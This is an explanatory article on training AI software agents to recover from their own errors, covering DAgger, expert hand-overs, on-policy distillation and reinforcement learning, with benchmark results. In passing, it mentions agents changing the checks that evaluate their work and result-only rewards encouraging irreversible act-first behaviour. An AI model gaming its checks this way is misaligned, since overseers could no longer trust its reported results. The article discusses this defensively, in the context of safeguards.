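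Most requests don't come with an exact statement to check the work against. "Add refunds to the billing program" leaves open what should happen to a discount on a returned item, and the company may not have decided. Even when the rule is clear, a test usually covers a few examples rather than every case, as a proof would. For a business plan or a medical report, it may take months to find out whether the work was good.

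Agents can also change many of the existing checks, but they can't make Lean accept an invalid step. A company can get part of this protection by keeping its acceptance tests outside the agent's workspace and taking the expected answers from a source the agent hasn't touched. For example, an accountant could supply 20 old statements with correct totals, and the harness could test the code against them before every merge. These tests would catch `round_cents` only if at least one statement included an amount such as 12.5 cents, for which the two rounding rules give different results.

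## Training a model on the situations it creates itself

Snapshots and acceptance checks limit the damage from an agent's mistakes, but the agent still has to work with any that get through. Developers can prepare a model for this by training it with on-policy data, which come from situations that the model's own actions lead to.

### What expert recordings leave out

Like the driving program in Bagnell's example, an agent that learns only from a stronger model's recorded runs gets no practice with its own mistakes. An expert at the billing task would read the old rounding code before writing any of its own, so its recordings wouldn't show an agent finding its own faulty `round_cents` at step 40.

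More recordings of an expert don't help if they show the same situations. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart on a floating track in the game Super Tux Kart. When it learned only from a human player's laps, it did not improve as they added more, because most of the laps were very similar. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A policy that copied it often got stuck right against an obstacle, because it had never learned what to do there.

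### DAgger

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the method that Ross and colleagues proposed instead:

1. The expert acts, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner and the expert act together. At each step the expert chooses the action with probability β, and otherwise the learner does.
3. For every state that the run reaches, the expert gives the action it would have taken there.
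4. These states and answers join the data from earlier rounds, and a new learner trains on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, usually with a smaller β. At the end, the developers keep the learner that does best on separate tests.

Suppose the billing agent is the learner and has reached step 20, where some totals are a cent low. If asked what to do there, the expert would compare the totals with the old code. This answer goes into the training data even though the expert would never have reached that state alone. The process has to repeat because each new learner makes somewhat different mistakes.

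In the simplest version, the expert acts alone in the first round and the learner acts alone afterwards. With this version, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. A kart trained with SMILe, an earlier method, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In the Mario game, halving β every round did slightly better than dropping it to zero after the first round (an average distance of 3,030 versus 2,980, on stages about 4,250 long). Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert got Mario out of places where the learner would have stayed stuck, which made the data more varied.

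The learner trains on states it reaches itself, so the linear bound on its extra loss applies if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

### Handing a run to an expert part way

The original DAgger gives no way to check the expert's advice, because the run may continue with the learner's action instead. Lauffer and colleagues made such checks possible for software agents. The student (the model in training) starts the task, and at a random turn between 0 and 30 an expert model takes over and finishes it. The researchers then test the finished patch and keep only the runs that pass. They call these runs on-policy expert corrections.

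The expert reads the student's history in the expert's usual format, with no sign that another model wrote it. The student later trains only on the expert's turns. Its own turns stay in the transcript as context, but the loss excludes them, so the student doesn't learn to repeat them.

On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, this gave relative gains over training on complete expert runs of 14% for a student with 7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 32 billion. The 13% matches a comparison in which the 32B student trained with the new method solved 39.0% of the 500 tasks instead of 34.4%, a difference of 23 tasks. The best 32B model learned from 961 corrected runs and 2,000 complete expert runs and solved 40.0%, compared with 36.0% for training on 3,000 complete expert runs.

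A comparison with an earlier model, SWE-smith-LM-32B, is less clear. Its developers trained it on about 5,000 expert runs and reported a score of 40.2%, but it scored only 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues reran it. The model Lauffer and colleagues trained scored 40.0%, which is 3.6 points above the rerun score and 0.2 points below the reported one. The rerun is the fairer comparison because both models worked in the same setup, but whatever lowered the older model's score might also have lowered the new one's.

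Masking was essential for the larger student but made no difference for the 7B student. Without it, the larger student scored 31.8%, barely above its 31.2% before this training. The states should come from the student, but training the student to copy its own actions can undo the benefit of copying the expert's.

Passing the tests is not enough to make a run worth copying. The researchers also had to remove runs that passed but in which an agent took the same action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. These made up only 3.6% of the runs for the larger student and 8.5% for the smaller one. Leaving them in lowered the larger student's score from 40.0% to 36.4% and made the smaller student worse than before the training, at 11% instead of 13.3% on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite.

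Later handovers seemed to help slightly more. Training on runs with a switch in the first seven turns gave 31.0%, compared with 32.6% for switches from turn 16 onwards, but the difference is only eight tasks. Selecting successful runs also has a drawback, since the student gets no examples of mistakes that the expert failed to repair.

### Mixing student and teacher turn by turn

Li and colleagues stayed closer to the original DAgger. A random draw decided whether the student or a stronger teacher model took each turn, and the teacher's preferred action went into the training data either way. The teacher took every turn in the first of five rounds, 80% in the second and 60% in the remaining three.

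They compared this with other training methods on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In on-policy distillation, the student acts alone and the teacher scores what the student writes.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
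| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Turn-by-turn mixing beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 and 3.6 points for the two students, or about 18 and 17 tasks. On 100 held-out tasks from the training collection, it led by only one and three tasks. The advantage is plausible because it appeared for both students, but it may be smaller than the main results suggest. The reinforcement learning result is hard to compare with the others because that method trained on 293 tasks, while the other methods could draw on 2,338.

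Even in the last round, the student rarely acted alone for long. If the teacher takes 60% of turns, the chance that the student takes the next five in a row is 0.4^5, or about 1%. So the student saw many states just after a mistake, but few in which it had built on a mistake for 20 turns. An agent working alone can easily reach such states.

### Whose states and whose actions

In on-policy distillation, the student completes the whole run. The teacher then assigns a probability to each token the student wrote, and training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did. This gives feedback on every token. But unlike turn-by-turn mixing, which needs only the teacher's actions, it requires the teacher's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

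Li and colleagues show that all these methods can be written in one form. Each adjusts the model to increase an average of

```
w × log π(a | s)
```

where s is a state, a is an action and w is a weight. The methods differ in where the three come from:

| Method | States | Actions | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying expert runs | The expert's | The expert's | 1 |
| DAgger | A mixture, then mostly the learner's | The expert's | 1 |
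| Handing over part way | The student's up to the switch, then the expert's from there | The expert's | 1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0 |
| Mixing turn by turn | A mixture | The teacher's | 1 |
| On-policy distillation | The student's | The student's | log of (teacher's probability / student's probability) |
| Reinforcement learning | The student's | The student's | How much better the result was than expected |

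The source of the actions matters most when the student almost never takes the right one. Suppose that an agent has just made a mistake and can either repair it or carry on. The teacher would repair it 90% of the time and the student 0.1% of the time. Copying the teacher's actions raises the model's internal score for "repair" in proportion to the difference between these probabilities, 0.9 − 0.001 ≈ 0.9. In on-policy distillation, the student first has to try the repair itself, so the average push is only

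```
0.001 × [ ln(0.9 / 0.001) − average w ]  =  0.001 × (6.8 + 2.3)  ≈  0.009
```

which is about 100 times weaker. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because it can reward a repair only after the student has tried it.

Following the teacher doesn't always help. *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) points out that the benefit of a teacher's action depends on whether the student can finish the task from the resulting state. For instance, a strong teacher might start by restructuring a whole module and leave a small student with a job it can't complete.

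### Recovering from one bad action

*PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a failure depends on a single mistake. It used ALFWorld, the simulated household, where a solver program can calculate the shortest way to complete a task from any state. The paper looked for mistakes that made the remaining solution longer or impossible. Of 262 failed runs by three Qwen3 models, 155 (59%) contained such a mistake, and the first one typically came around turns 8 to 12 of 30.

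They then replayed 72 of the 8B model's failed runs with different corrections:

| Correction | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Replace one later action with the solver's | 17% |
| Replace the mistake itself | 59% |
| Leave the mistake and use the solver's actions for the next two turns | 58% |

Most of these failures were therefore still avoidable after the mistake, but the model almost never recovered without help.

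On-policy distillation did little to change this. It lowered the overall failure rate from 79% to 56%, but the share of tasks that failed after one of these mistakes fell only from 51% to 49%. The model learned to avoid the original mistake, whose typical probability dropped from 99.9% to under 0.001%, but it did not learn to take the solver's action, whose probability stayed below 1% in every case.

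In He and colleagues' own method, a teacher reads each finished run and names a better action for the turn with the mistake and for each of the next few turns. A copy of the student gets the recovery action as a hint and writes a response that leads to it. The student then trains on that response without seeing the hint. When they replayed the 72 runs from just after the mistake, an 8B model trained this way recovered more than three times as often as one trained with standard on-policy distillation.

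Training to prevent mistakes still helped more than training to recover from them. A 1.7B student solved 72.5% of the household tasks after training only on prevention, 64.7% after training only on recovery, and 73.7% after training on both. On SWE-bench Verified, the full method raised another model's score by 3.2 points, while standard on-policy distillation raised it by 0.2.

### Measuring the shift

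Lauffer and colleagues measured how far a student's transcripts move away from an expert's. They ran each model 50 times on ten software tasks and used another neural network to turn the transcript at every turn into a list of 4,096 numbers. For each turn, they calculated the Fréchet distance between the two groups of transcripts:

```
distance  =  |μ_S − μ_E|²  +  trace( Σ_S + Σ_E − 2(Σ_S Σ_E)^(1/2) )
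```

Here μ is a group's average position and Σ describes its spread, with S for the student and E for the expert. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and rose more slowly after that. Random subsets of the expert's runs stayed close together throughout. The students had already trained on this expert's runs, so imitation had not removed the shift.

The later part of the curve is less certain because some runs have ended by then. If the student's remaining runs are mostly on hard tasks and the expert's are on a different mix, that difference will also raise the distance. The distance also includes harmless differences in wording.

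Li and colleagues measured disagreement in actions instead. They let students work on 100 tasks and compared the student's and teacher's probabilities for what the student wrote:

```
reverse KL  =  average of ln( student's probability / teacher's probability )
```

This gap fell from 0.27 to 0.10 early in supervised fine-tuning but later rose to 0.126, while with turn-by-turn mixing it stayed near 0.10. At 0.10, the student gives its own tokens about 11% more probability than the teacher does, and at 0.126 about 13%. The rise is modest but fits the idea that expert runs stop being useful for the states the student reaches.

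Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a third measure in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*. They found that the teacher assigned lower probability to the student's words from turn to turn, as measured by perplexity. They conclude that the teacher's advice becomes less reliable as the run moves into unfamiliar states. That may be right, but a reliable teacher should also assign low probability to a student's mistakes, so perplexity alone can't show whether the teacher has become less reliable or the student is performing badly.

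Reading the student's history can also bring a teacher's predictions too close to the student's. In *State-OPD* (2026), disagreement between student and teacher fell over a run when the student's earlier reasoning stayed in the transcript and rose when it was removed, although the student's responses were identical. The teacher seems to have followed the student's reasoning, much as models followed wrong drafts in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. A low reverse KL late in a run may therefore mean that the student has influenced the teacher, which also makes the figures from Li and colleagues harder to interpret.

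One way to keep the teacher in familiar states is to let it act often at first and then gradually withdraw it. Li, Zheng and colleagues reduced the teacher's share of turns from 100% to zero over the first 80% of training. Across three simulated tasks, a 1.7B student trained this way had an average success rate of 19.9%, compared with 16.1% for ordinary on-policy distillation. Fixing the teacher's share at 25%, 50% or 75% did not improve success, and the 75% share gave the lowest rate, 14.8%. Partial-credit scores rose with the teacher's share, so these students apparently learned good intermediate steps but not how to finish a task alone.

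This seems to conflict with the software results, where the teacher's share never fell below 60%. But one method trains on the teacher's action in every state, including on the student's turns, while the other only adjusts the probabilities of what the student wrote on those turns. No one has compared the two schedules with the rest of the method held constant.

*Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes another option, a rollback method called MOTAB. It monitors the student's run, and when the run strays too far, it returns to the last safe state and has the teacher continue from there.

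### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, so a model can discover repairs that no one has shown it and become better than any available expert.

The main difficulty is getting a useful training signal. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, samples several runs of the same task and compares each result with the group's average. If every run fails, there is no difference to learn from. With a 1% chance of success per run, a group of eight contains at least one success only 1 − 0.99^8 = 7.7% of the time. *ATOD* (2026) uses both rewards and frequent feedback from a teacher, gradually shifting the balance between them during training.

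*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) was an early success in training a model to improve its own first answer. On a set of math problems, the trained model's accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points between its first and second answers. It corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before training, and changed only 1.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, down from 15.8%. Supervised fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and corrected answers worked nearly as well as this method for repairing a fixed set of faulty programs that the model had not written, but it made the model worse at correcting its own code.

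More recent work suggests that reinforcement learning on long tasks mainly improves recovery from errors. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave a 4B model the same states before and after such training, in a coding task and a grid game called FrozenLake. In ordinary states, the trained model chose the better action only 46.8% of the time in coding and 42.8% in the game. When the researchers planted an error on the previous turn, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The trained model also completed more of the runs with planted errors than the untrained model did, 38.5% versus 22.9% in coding and 51.3% versus 38.6% in the game.

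In the one-number model of errors, this would mean a higher repair rate r without a lower rate of new errors u. Such a model does best when it has time to repair its work. On the coding task, Zhu and colleagues measured the share of problems that the 4B model solved at least once in eight attempts:

| Share of the usual turns allowed | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After training with varied limits |
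|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| 50% | 43.5% | 48.0% | 54.3% |
| 100% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |

With few turns, ordinary training made the model worse. The final column shows a simple remedy, which is to vary the turn limit between tasks during training and let the model see how many turns remain. Tight limits leave less room for retries, so the model has to make better early decisions.

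Rewarding only the final result can also teach an agent to act first and repair later. That works when the agent is editing a file, but not when it takes an action that no one can undo, such as making a payment. In the coding task, the average quality of individual actions fell during ordinary training, even as the final results improved.

The planted errors may also be easier to notice than the ones a model makes itself. The billing agent's rounding mistake, for example, passed its first test and looked like normal code. *ReflectPO* (2026), which presents a reinforcement learning method designed specifically for recovery, reports that its agents can find and correct their own errors "to some extent" and describes the general problem as open.

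### How far the results reach

Most of these student models are small. Li and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The largest student had 4 billion in Li, Zheng and colleagues' study and 32 billion in Lauffer and colleagues' study. Small students differ more from their teachers and so have more to gain. In Li, Zheng and colleagues' study, the relative improvement in success fell from 33% for a student with 0.6 billion parameters to 20% for one with 4 billion.

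The most capable models also have no stronger model to learn from. A human expert could take the teacher's place, or the model could teach itself using hints. He et al. tried the second option with their 8B student. The self-taught student came within 5 points of the version with a stronger teacher on two kinds of task but fell 10 points short on ALFWorld.

The two main studies of software agents cover only software and rely on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark from 2024. Their best score on it is 40.0%, compared with the 76.1% that Verdent's agent reached on its first attempt. These methods may help weak agents with the basics, such as submitting a patch at all, more than they would help an agent that already does this reliably. In Li and colleagues' study, the untrained 4B model submitted a patch in 52% of tasks, and every method except reinforcement learning raised this to at least 97%.

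Training episodes are also much shorter than the tasks agents now take on. Lauffer and colleagues limited training transcripts to about 33,000 tokens, and Li and colleagues allowed 64,000 tokens and 100 turns. The ALFWorld runs in He and colleagues' analysis stopped after 30 turns. Agents that work for days will spend most of their time beyond these limits, in states that contain far more of their own earlier work.
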